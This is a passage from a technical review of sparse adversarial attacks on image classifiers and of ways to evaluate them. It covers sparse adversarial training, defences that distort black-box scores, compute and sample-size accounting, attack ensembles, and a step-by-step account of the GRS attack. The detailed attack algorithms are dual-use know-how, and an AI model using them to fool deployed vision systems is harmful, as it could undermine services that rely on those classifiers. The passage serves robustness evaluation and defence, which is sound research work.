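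The sAT result is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to handle only the attack used in training. One model trained this way with a budget of 20 pixels classified 77.5% of clean images correctly but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. Scaling down the attack's changes never brought accuracy below 69.1%. The main problem was therefore that the attack chose the wrong pixels, not the size of its changes. Some established remedies adjust only the size, so they did not solve the problem.

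Zhong and colleagues link the failure to an uneven loss surface, meaning the adversarial loss as a function of the model's weights. Lemma 1, by contrast, concerns curvature with respect to a pixel's colour. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one, which makes the training gradient jump. Their bound on the jump grows with the distance between the old worst perturbation and the new one.

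Under a sparse limit, the distance between two allowed perturbations can be very large. With the 120-pixel training budget, they can differ by the full range of values in 720 features, which gives a Euclidean distance of up to about 27. For the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the maximum is about 7 for l1, 3.5 for l-infinity and 1 for l2. The measured curvature around trained models was also higher for sparse training than for the other three, even with a budget of a single pixel.

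The remedy, Fast-LS-l0, still uses one attack iteration but smooths the loss in two ways. It replaces each image's fixed label with soft labels, a running average that includes the model's own earlier predictions, and it uses the TRADES loss, which balances clean and attacked images. It also adds random noise to the training images, which may help by disturbing more pixels than the attack selects. One-step sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 31.0%. Adding only noise raised it to 46.9%, adding only soft labels raised it to 61.4%, and adding both raised it to 63.0%.

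The next table compares the result with slower training on CIFAR-10, again with 20 pixels.

| Training method | Attack iterations | No attack | Sparse-RS | sPGD (better version) | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| sAT with soft labels | 20 | 80.4% | 55.7% | 74.0% | 55.5% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 82.2% | 66.1% | 72.2% | 65.5% |
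| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 82.5% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 took 50 minutes to train, compared with five and a half hours for sTRADES, and reached a slightly higher robust accuracy. It lost about seven points of accuracy on clean images.

The gap between sPGD and Sparse-RS shrank from 19.9 points on sTRADES to 1.8 on the new model. The ensemble also did 2.4 points better than Sparse-RS alone, so sPGD broke images that Sparse-RS missed, which it hardly ever did on sTRADES. Both results suggest that the new model's gradients are more useful to an attacker. Smoothing does not always have this effect, since sAT with soft labels still has an 18-point gap.

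### Defences that mislead black-box attacks

Checking every change protects an attack only if the model returns its true scores. Some defences exploit this by altering the scores that a deployed model returns while keeping its predicted class. For example, random logit scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the scores in each reply by a random factor.

Rejecting every change that appears to raise the margin then becomes a weakness. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.5 and the first reply multiplies it by 0.6, so the attack records 0.9. A good change lowers the true margin to 1.2, but the next reply multiplies it by 5, so the attack sees 6.0 and rejects the change. It will keep rejecting good changes until a reply uses another small factor.

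Dashtbani and colleagues tested Square Attack, the l-infinity relative of Sparse-RS, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its success rate fell from 100% to 59.9% when the factors ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.1% when they ranged up to 1,000. An attacker can respond by repeating each query and averaging the replies. In a separate test with factors up to 10, averaging ten replies per step raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% but took ten times as many queries. If the service returns the scaled scores themselves, the attacker can instead divide the margin by another difference between scores, such as the highest minus the third-highest. The random factor cancels, so one query per step is enough.

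Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) propose a defense that uses no randomness, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. GCD uses the model's gradients to choose false probabilities, so that the direction an attacker infers from them points away from the most damaging one. It keeps the predicted class and limits the total change to the probabilities. Averaging over repeated queries does not help the attacker, because the same image always gets the same probabilities.

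The one sparse attack tested, BruSLeAttack, had a limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 79.8% of images when the model had no defence, 51.8% with random logit scaling and 38.6% with GCD. Adding noise to the input image did not help, as the attack still succeeded on 82.9% of images.

Their theory only partly supports the sparse result. For very small steps, the probability that a random search makes the wrong decision is at least the angle between the true and false directions divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images under Square Attack, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which would mean roughly one wrong decision in seven. But the guarantee weakens as steps get larger, for the same reason that Lemma 1 does, and sparse attacks take large steps because they change whole pixels. The evidence that GCD works against sparse attacks therefore comes from the experiment.

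An attack designed for a particular defence can also undo much of its benefit. AAA, a defence from 2022, reshapes the scores so that in some ranges an attack's real progress looks like a setback. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it with an attack that reverses direction after ten failures in a row, deliberately increasing the apparent loss for a while. This raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Javeri and colleagues found that, on an ImageNet transformer, the same strategy succeeded on 30.1% of images against GCD, compared with 40.5% against AAA.

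Neither paper tested its defence with white-box attacks. All the attacks in both evaluations, including the adaptive ones, use only the scores the model returns. This is reasonable for a service that outsiders can only query, but it means the success rates do not measure the model's robustness.

These two defences never change the predicted class, so any image that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one, and the model's true robust accuracy stays the same. Zhong and Liu measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under both sPGD and Sparse-RS, with each attack allowed to change up to 20 pixels.

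## What does an evaluation cost in passes, hours and sample size?

An evaluator with limited computing time has to divide it among attacks, steps per attack and test images. Published comparisons divide it differently, and the amount of work in a step also varies between them. One step of sPGD, SAIF or σ-zero runs the model forward and then backward to get a gradient, while one query of Sparse-RS or CornerSearch only runs it forward.

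### Counting passes

Cinà and colleagues count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query, so 1,000 steps of σ-zero count as 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the same 1,000 steps count as 3,000 forward passes. Zhong and Liu make no adjustment and give sPGD and Sparse-RS 10,000 iterations each. The table shows how many queries Sparse-RS should get under each rule.

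| Rule | To match 1,000 white-box steps | To match 10,000 white-box steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal iterations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A backward pass counts as one forward pass | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| A backward pass counts as two forward passes | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A common rule of thumb for training counts a backward pass as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the model's weights and its activations. An attack needs only the gradient for the image. If the code skips the weight gradients, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the count of 2,000 is probably more accurate.

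The choice can affect a close ranking. On C1, the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 4.6 points with 24 features when Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries. Sparse-RS's success rate was 10.4 points higher with 10,000 queries than with 2,000. If its success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of queries, 3,000 queries would cut σ-zero's lead to about two points.

Giving both attacks the same number of iterations favours sPGD, which makes two passes for every one that Sparse-RS makes. Sparse-RS's wins on l-infinity-trained convolutional networks are therefore more impressive, because it used half as many passes. sPGD's leads on l2-trained and l1-trained models might shrink if Sparse-RS had more queries, since Zhong and Liu report that it was still improving at 10,000.

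### Hours on a graphics card

Zhong and Liu timed the attacks against sTRADES, their most robust model, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 20 pixels, using one NVIDIA V100 graphics card. The last column shows their times multiplied by ten, as an estimate for the full test set of 10,000 images.

| Attack | Minutes for 1,000 images | Hours for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD (sparse) | 42 | 7.0 |
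| sPGD (unprojected) | 45 | 7.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 59 | 9.8 |
| SparseFool | 92 | 15 |
| SAIF | 122 | 20 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 148 | 25 |
| CornerSearch | 604 | 101 |
| PGD0 | 750 | 125 |

CornerSearch would need more than four days for one model at one budget. PGD0 was even slower, partly because it was set to run one untargeted and nine targeted attacks, each with 300 iterations and five restarts, for a total of 15,000 iterations. SAIF ran for only 3,000 iterations but took almost three times as long as sPGD did for 10,000, so each SAIF iteration took about ten times as long. SAIF has to evaluate the model again to check whether a step improved the objective, but that can't explain a factor of ten, so much of the difference probably comes from the code.

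Running time does not follow the number of passes for Sparse-RS either. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* timed Sparse-RS and the sparse version of sPGD on three less robust CIFAR-10 models, using a newer card, the NVIDIA L40. For 1,000 images, sPGD took 117 to 172 seconds and Sparse-RS took 277 to 423, although a Sparse-RS query has no backward pass. On a small network and a fast card, the work between passes evidently takes longer than the passes themselves, so Croce and colleagues' statement that the forward pass dominates Sparse-RS's running time does not hold there.

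It is more accurate for larger models. On I4, the ImageNet transformer, the times and query counts published by Cinà and colleagues work out to about 1.0 millisecond per Sparse-RS query and 3.8 milliseconds per sPGD step. An evaluator who wants to know which attack is faster therefore has to time both on the model being tested. Pass counts are better for comparing the methods themselves, since a programmer can speed up slow code without changing the attack.

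Image size affects CornerSearch most, because its ranking stage tests every pixel. Zhong and Liu estimated that one run at 224 by 224 pixels would take nearly a week on one graphics card, and they left the attack out of those experiments. They tested the other attacks at that size on 500 images. If their estimate also assumes 500 images, CornerSearch would take about 20 minutes per image, close to the 16 minutes that Croce and Hein measured on Restricted ImageNet in 2019.

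### Why robust models take longer

sPGD and Sparse-RS stop working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. An image that survives uses the full allowance, so the average number of steps per image is at least

$$\rho_a \times N$$

where N is the step limit and ρ_a is robust accuracy under the attack. The sparse version of sPGD left 84.6% of images correctly classified on sTRADES, so with a limit of 10,000 it needed at least 8,460 steps per image on average. On an l-infinity-trained model where it left 9.0%, the surviving images account for only 900.

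Cinà and colleagues report the average number of passes per image for a budget of 24 features, with each attack limited to 2,000 passes. Sparse-RS used an average of 80 on C5, an ordinary model, and 1,470 on C3, which was trained against l1 perturbations. The sparse version of sPGD averaged 20 and 1,390. An attack's running time on an ordinary model is therefore a poor predictor of its running time on a robust one. The V100 times above are close to the worst case for sPGD, because it failed on almost every image that sTRADES classified correctly.

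Sparse-AutoAttack also saves little time on such a model. It runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, but so many survived on sTRADES that it took 148 minutes, about the sum of its three attacks' individual times.

A minimum-norm attack keeps running after its first success, so its running time barely depends on the model's robustness. On C3, σ-zero took 0.43 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 when it searched for the minimum and 0.15 seconds when it stopped at 24 features. A full curve of robustness against budget therefore took about as long as three runs at the 24-feature budget.

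### What more steps buy

The next table sets the success rates that Cinà and colleagues found with 24 features beside those from runs five times as long.

| Attack | C1, short | C1, long | C3, short | C3, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 82.9% | 30.9% | 38.4% |
| sPGD (sparse) | 66.4% | 71.9% | 31.8% | 34.6% |
| sPGD (unprojected) | 66.3% | 69.7% | 36.2% | 37.3% |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 80.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% |

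Sparse-RS gained the most on both models. It tests one proposed change per query, so it improves slowly but keeps finding better perturbations late in the run. The gradient attacks find most of their successes early. σ-zero had reached 63.6% on C1 after 100 steps.

Zhong and Liu tested a wider range, from 20 to 10,000 iterations, on five CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 20 pixels. On all except sTRADES, sPGD was far ahead of Sparse-RS in runs of less than about 1,000 iterations. Part of that lead comes from counting iterations instead of passes, since 300 iterations of sPGD take as much computation as 600 or 900 queries. But below about 100 iterations, Sparse-RS is so weak that doubling or tripling the run would not close the gap. sPGD's advantage was also clear on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the attacks could change 200 pixels and had many more combinations to search.

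Short runs matter because adversarial training attacks every training image again in every epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Zhong and Liu trained for 100 epochs, so 20 iterations per attack add up to 100 million. Zhong and colleagues report that, with the same soft labels and added noise, sTRADES took 5 hours 22 minutes with 20 attack iterations and 50 minutes with one, or about 14 minutes for each additional iteration. On ImageNet-100 the times were 360 and 44 hours, or almost 17 hours per additional iteration. At the CIFAR-10 rate, training against a 1,000-iteration attack would take about ten days.

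Sparse-RS makes little progress in 20 queries. In the linear model used earlier to estimate its query count, where any of the 100 best pixels counts as good, about two of its 20 pixels would be good by then. sPGD's first gradient estimates how changing each of the 1,024 pixels would affect the loss. These estimates are rough, but over 20 iterations they produce much stronger perturbations than random swaps do. A model trained on Sparse-RS's early attempts would mostly learn to handle random coloured pixels, which fits the trivial robustness that Zhong and Liu found when they tried such training.

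### The price of testing fewer images

Evaluators often save time by attacking only part of the test set. If the n images are a random sample and a share p of them survives, the 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval is widest at 50%. The table gives its half-width in percentage points.

| Images tested | At 5% robust accuracy | At 20% | At 50% |
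|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it can give an interval of zero width. If an attack breaks all 500 images in a sample, about 0.6% of images in the wider population could still survive it.

This interval covers only the error from sampling images. It leaves out the attack's own failures, which always make the model look more robust. When computing time is short, it is therefore usually better to cut images than steps. For Sparse-RS on C1, a limit of 2,000 queries per image on 10,000 images gave a success rate 10.4 points lower than a limit of 10,000 did. Running the longer attack on only 2,000 images would add a sampling error of about ±1.7 points. At the average query counts that Cinà and colleagues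 report, it would also take fewer queries in total, 5.1 million compared with 7.7 million for the shorter attack on all the images.

Sampling can affect a comparison even when both results come from the same paper. On I4, with 100 features and 1,000 images, the success rate of unprojected sPGD fell from 66.0% to 64.1% with five times as many steps. sPGD's step sizes are constant, so a longer run from the same random start on the same images would keep every earlier success. The drop must come from different starts or images, and it is well within the sampling error of about three points.

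Several published tables compare results from different numbers of images, usually because CornerSearch is so slow. Zhong and Liu tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 10,000, and Zhong and colleagues also limited it to 1,000. The ImageNet table by Croce and colleagues uses 100 images for CornerSearch and the white-box attack SAPF, and 500 for the other attacks. In the CIFAR-10 table of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the sample size varies by model, but every attack on a given model uses the same images, so this affects only comparisons between models.

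Most of CornerSearch's deficits are too large for the sample size to matter, but some close results are not reliable. With 10 pixels on the l1-APGD model, it trailed Sparse-RS by 0.3 points, but its figure is uncertain by about three points, so either attack could be stronger. On the ImageNet VGG model, it trailed PGD0 by five points, but the uncertainty in that difference is about eight points, so these two attacks can't be ranked either.

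Running both attacks on the same images makes a comparison much more precise, because the images that both break or both miss cancel out. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the images that exactly one of the two attacks broke. If the attacks were equally strong, either one would be equally likely to have broken each of those images. On sTRADES, GRS alone broke 101 of the 2,000 images and Sparse-RS alone broke 33. Equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in a billion. If the two results had come from separate samples of 2,000 images, a gap in robust accuracy as large as the 3.4 points observed would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A paper that publishes the result for each image lets later researchers make the more precise comparison without rerunning its attacks.

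## How should attacks be combined into one evaluation?

An evaluator can run several attacks on the same images and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The combined robust accuracy is never higher than the strongest attack's, and it is lower whenever another attack breaks an image that the strongest one missed.

AutoAttack, which works under l-infinity and l2 limits, is the model for such ensembles. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from two improved versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, including the black-box Square Attack. Most papers at the time relied on PGD alone. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for all but two models it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They proposed it as a minimal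 test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) applies the same idea to a pixel budget. It runs the unprojected version of sPGD, then the sparse version (which the code calls "projected"), then Sparse-RS. Each attack gets up to 10,000 iterations per image and runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten images and the model misclassifies image 1 without any attack. The table shows what each attack does alone and in sequence.

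| Attack | Images broken alone | Robust accuracy alone | Images attacked in sequence | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD (unprojected) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% | 2 to 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| sPGD (sparse) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 30% | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8 |
| Sparse-RS | 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 | 40% | 9, 10 | 9 |

Only image 10 is still classified correctly under every attack, so robust accuracy is 10%, compared with 30% under the strongest single attack. Sparse-RS is the only attack that breaks image 9, even though it ties for the weakest attack here.

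In the 18 main settings of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sAA broke at most 2.1 percentage points more images than its strongest member. Combining attacks helps more by protecting against choosing the wrong one, such as sPGD on sAT.

Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step sizes and momentum, which had not helped sPGD, and also AutoAttack's targeted attacks on nine wrong classes. With the same total number of backward passes, sPGD was stronger when it used them all for an untargeted attack. That may be because a long sPGD run already contains many separate searches.

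sAA uses the most compute on images that survive all three attacks. If one unit is 10,000 forward passes and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each of the two versions of sPGD takes up to 3 units and Sparse-RS takes up to 1, so the maximum is 7 units per image. The average depends on the model. It is at least 0.8 units per image on an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model and at least 5.4 on sTRADES, counting only the images that survive each stage.

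The order of the attacks affects how much compute the evaluation uses but, apart from random variation, not the result. Zhong and Liu chose their order for efficiency and success rate, but it suits some models better than others. On sTRADES, for example, running Sparse-RS first would use at most 4.7 units per image.

The code released with *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* can also run each attack on every image and combine the results afterwards. This takes longer, but it shows which attack broke which image, information that the faster sequence loses.

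### GRS, step by step

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the 2026 attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, is meant to combine the benefits of sPGD and Sparse-RS. It keeps Sparse-RS's acceptance rule but uses the gradient to choose the swaps.

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours, runs the model forward and backward, and then repeats these steps:

1. It decides how many pixels to swap, using Sparse-RS's schedule with α_init = 0.8.
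2. It scores every unchanged pixel by how much the gradient predicts the margin would fall if that pixel took its best colour.
3. It scores every changed pixel by how much the gradient predicts it is lowering the margin now.
4. It draws pixels to add, favouring high scores, and pixels to drop, favouring low ones. It skips any pixel it has already proposed since the last accepted swap.
5. It sets each channel of a new pixel to 1 if the margin's gradient there is negative and to 0 otherwise.
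6. It runs the model on the new image. If the true margin has fallen, it keeps the swap and clears the list of proposed pixels. Otherwise it returns to the previous perturbation.

The search ends when the model misclassifies the image or the steps run out. GRS clears the list early if too few pixels remain that it has not yet proposed.

The score for adding pixel i is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big)$$

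where x_ic is the pixel's original value in channel c and g_ic is the gradient of the margin. (While the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS uses the gradient of the negative cross-entropy instead.) Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the gradients −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.24, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.05 and 0.18. The score is 0.47, and if GRS draws this pixel it turns it pure red.

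GRS does not simply take the highest-scoring pixels. It standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and draws each pixel with a probability proportional to

$$e^{z_i/T}$$

where z_i is the standardised score, with its sign reversed for pixels to drop. The temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. It is 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to enter as an average one. For removals it is 1, so a changed pixel whose contribution is two standard deviations below average is about 7.4 times as likely to leave.

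The removals follow the gradient more closely because it often ranks changed pixels more reliably than unchanged ones, especially on ImageNet. On four robust ImageNet models, removing a pixel chosen at temperature T = 1 raised the margin by 35% to 37% less than removing a random one. At T = 4, the difference was only 13% to 14%. In tuning runs on two of these models, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. A few pixels have extremely high scores on such models, and at a low temperature the attack rarely proposes any others.

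### Which parts of GRS matter

The next table shows how many points robust accuracy rose when the researchers changed one part of the attack. They tested the last three changes on an earlier version of GRS, which performed equally well on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Five CIFAR-10 settings | Five ImageNet models, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every swap | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| Allow repeated proposals | 4.0 on sTRADES, at most 0.4 elsewhere | 1.1 to 2.0 on three models, none on two |
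| Give new pixels random corner colours | 0.9 to 2.5 | not tested |
| Choose pixels uniformly at random | 0.5 to 1.3 | not tested |
| Make no use of the gradient | 1.3 to 5.9 | not tested |

The acceptance rule matters far more than the gradient. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, accepting every swap raised robust accuracy from 3.3% to 27.3%, compared with 5.3% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

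### GRS against the ensemble

The main comparison has 18 settings: 13 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels. On 17 of them, GRS was within one point of sAA or stronger, and it matched or beat the best member of the ensemble. It was significantly stronger than sAA on eight settings, level on nine and significantly weaker on one. GRS uses at most 3 units of compute per image, compared with 7 for sAA. If a backward pass is counted as only one forward pass, the figures are 2 and 5, so the ratio is almost the same.

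The table shows robust accuracy in some of these settings. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either sAA or GRS broke it.

| Model | Best member of sAA | sAA | GRS | Broken only by GRS / only by sAA | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag (l-infinity) | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 67 / 16 | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag (l2) | 5.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 15 / 50 | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi (l2) | 15.4% | 13.7% | 11.8% | 26 / 7 | 11.1% |
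| CIFAR-10, sAT | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 66 / 58 | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6 / 13 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 50 / 30 | 23.4% |

GRS was weaker than sAA on the l2-trained Sehwag model, and weaker there than either version of sPGD alone. Giving the earlier version of GRS more computation did not close the gap. After 23,000 steps, which took 6.9 units of computation, it still left 5.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 4.7% for sAA. Outside the 18 main settings, GRS was also significantly weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, by six images out of 1,000.

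Some of the eight wins are narrower than others. On XCiT, and on an l2-trained CIFAR-10 model where the split was 28 to 13, equally strong attacks would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. With 18 tests, one such result could easily be luck. The wins on the four l-infinity-trained convolutional networks are much clearer.

The comparison included no l1-trained models, and nobody has yet repeated it independently. The researchers tuned and evaluated GRS on different images, but used some of the same models for both. On ImageNet, though, the changes they chose using two models also lowered robust accuracy on the other three, by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

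### What a second attack adds

On the ordinary ResNet-50, sAA left 26 of the 1,000 images unbroken and GRS left 33. GRS broke six of the 26 and sAA broke 13 of the 33, so 20 survived both attacks, a robust accuracy of 2.0%. Each attack therefore misses images that the other breaks. On sAT, the two attacks' results differ by only 0.4 points, but combining them lowers robust accuracy by about three points.

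Part of this gain comes from running an attack again from a different random start. Two runs of the earlier version of GRS use up to 6 units, while sAA and GRS together use up to 10. The two runs left fewer images unbroken than sAA and GRS together on six of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, more on six, and the same share on one. On the l2-trained Sehwag model, adding a different kind of attack helped more than a second run. The two runs left 5.1% of images unbroken, while sAA and GRS together left 3.9%.

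A second start was also usually better than a longer run. The two 10,000-step runs beat the single 23,000-step run on nine of the 13 settings, although they used slightly less compute.

### Ensembles for the whole curve

Minimum-norm attacks can also form an ensemble that keeps the smallest perturbation any member finds for each image. Unlike sAA and GRS, it evaluates robustness at every budget at once.

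Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built such ensembles automatically in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds a run or extends an existing one, choosing the option that most reduces the gap to the best known perturbations per extra pass. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) similarly maximised the gain in success rate per extra iteration.

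For sparse attacks, with sparsity measured in features, Scionis and colleagues' method chose mostly σ-zero. Its ensemble of 4,000 passes per image allots 3,200 to σ-zero (mostly for new random starts), 600 to PDPGD and 200 to FMN. The versions with 8,000 and 12,000 passes add targeted runs, so targeting can be worthwhile for σ-zero even though it was not for sPGD. On 13 models not used to build the ensemble, the largest version scored 98.1% to 99.8% on *AttackBench*'s optimality measure.

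Those scores compare the ensemble only with the attacks it could have included, all of which use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for models that hide useful gradients. This matters for sAT and sTRADES, which rank fourth and first for sparse robustness among 20 CIFAR-10 models under the largest ensemble. An evaluator who uses this ensemble should therefore add Sparse-RS.

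The ensembles also allow a short first test. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, running more passes on the new model cannot change their order. A stronger attack could still change it by lowering the established model's curve.

### A procedure for an evaluator

1. Decide whether to count pixels or features, and choose several budgets before seeing any results. The GRS experiments used 20, 50 and 100 pixels on ImageNet. At least one budget should be large enough to bring robust accuracy close to zero.

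2. Choose attacks that fit the unit, the model and the available computing time. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Situation | Attacks | Maximum units per image and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, ample computing time | sAA and GRS | 10 |
| Pixels, limited computing time | GRS and Sparse-RS | 4 |
| Features | σ-zero and Sparse-RS, 10,000 steps each | 4, with σ-zero covering every budget |
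| Gradients unavailable or too expensive | Sparse-RS from several random starts | 1 per start |

   sAA already has public code, so it is the easiest choice for pixels. If the model has an unusual defence, such as altered scores, adapt the attacks to it or test the model without that layer.

3. Double the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling by an amount that would affect the conclusion. Then repeat the attack from a new random start, because an attack can settle at a poor result. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levelled off at a worse loss than their adaptive version reached, whatever its step size.

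4. Run all the attacks on the same images and take the worst case for each one. Keep the successes from short runs and earlier starts, since a valid adversarial example remains valid however the attack found it.

5. Check every success by running the model again. The researchers behind GRS confirmed that the model misclassified the image, that at most k pixels had changed and that every value was between 0 and 1.

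6. Report the result for each attack as well as the combined figure. Give the forward and backward passes, the number of images and how they were selected, the random seeds, the code version, the loss and any changed settings. Publish the result for each image if possible. The name of an ensemble is not enough. In their appendix, Zhong and Liu call sAA an ensemble of five attacks but list only three.

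### Signs of a failed evaluation

Any of the following suggests that the attacks have missed many adversarial examples or that the code contains an error:

- Sparse-RS breaks many more images than the white-box attacks. This points to gradient masking.
- Robust accuracy barely falls as the budget grows, or stays well above zero when the attack may change almost the whole image.
- Robust accuracy rises with a larger budget on the same images. Every perturbation allowed at 10 pixels is also allowed at 20, so the attack must have missed some at 20.
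- Doubling the steps or changing the random seed still breaks many more images.
- Two attacks have similar scores but break very different images. Each search is then incomplete, and a third attack may well find more.
- Some successes fail the final check, for example because the attack changed more than k pixels.
- Most entries of the gradient are exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this on a CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient vanished in ordinary computer arithmetic. Dividing all the scores by a constant left every prediction unchanged but made PGD much more effective.

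Software can detect some of these problems. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six automatic indicators for gradient-based attacks, with a fix for each type of failure, and tested them on more than 15 models. The indicators are based on how the attack's optimisation behaves, so they do not replace a comparison with a gradient-free attack.
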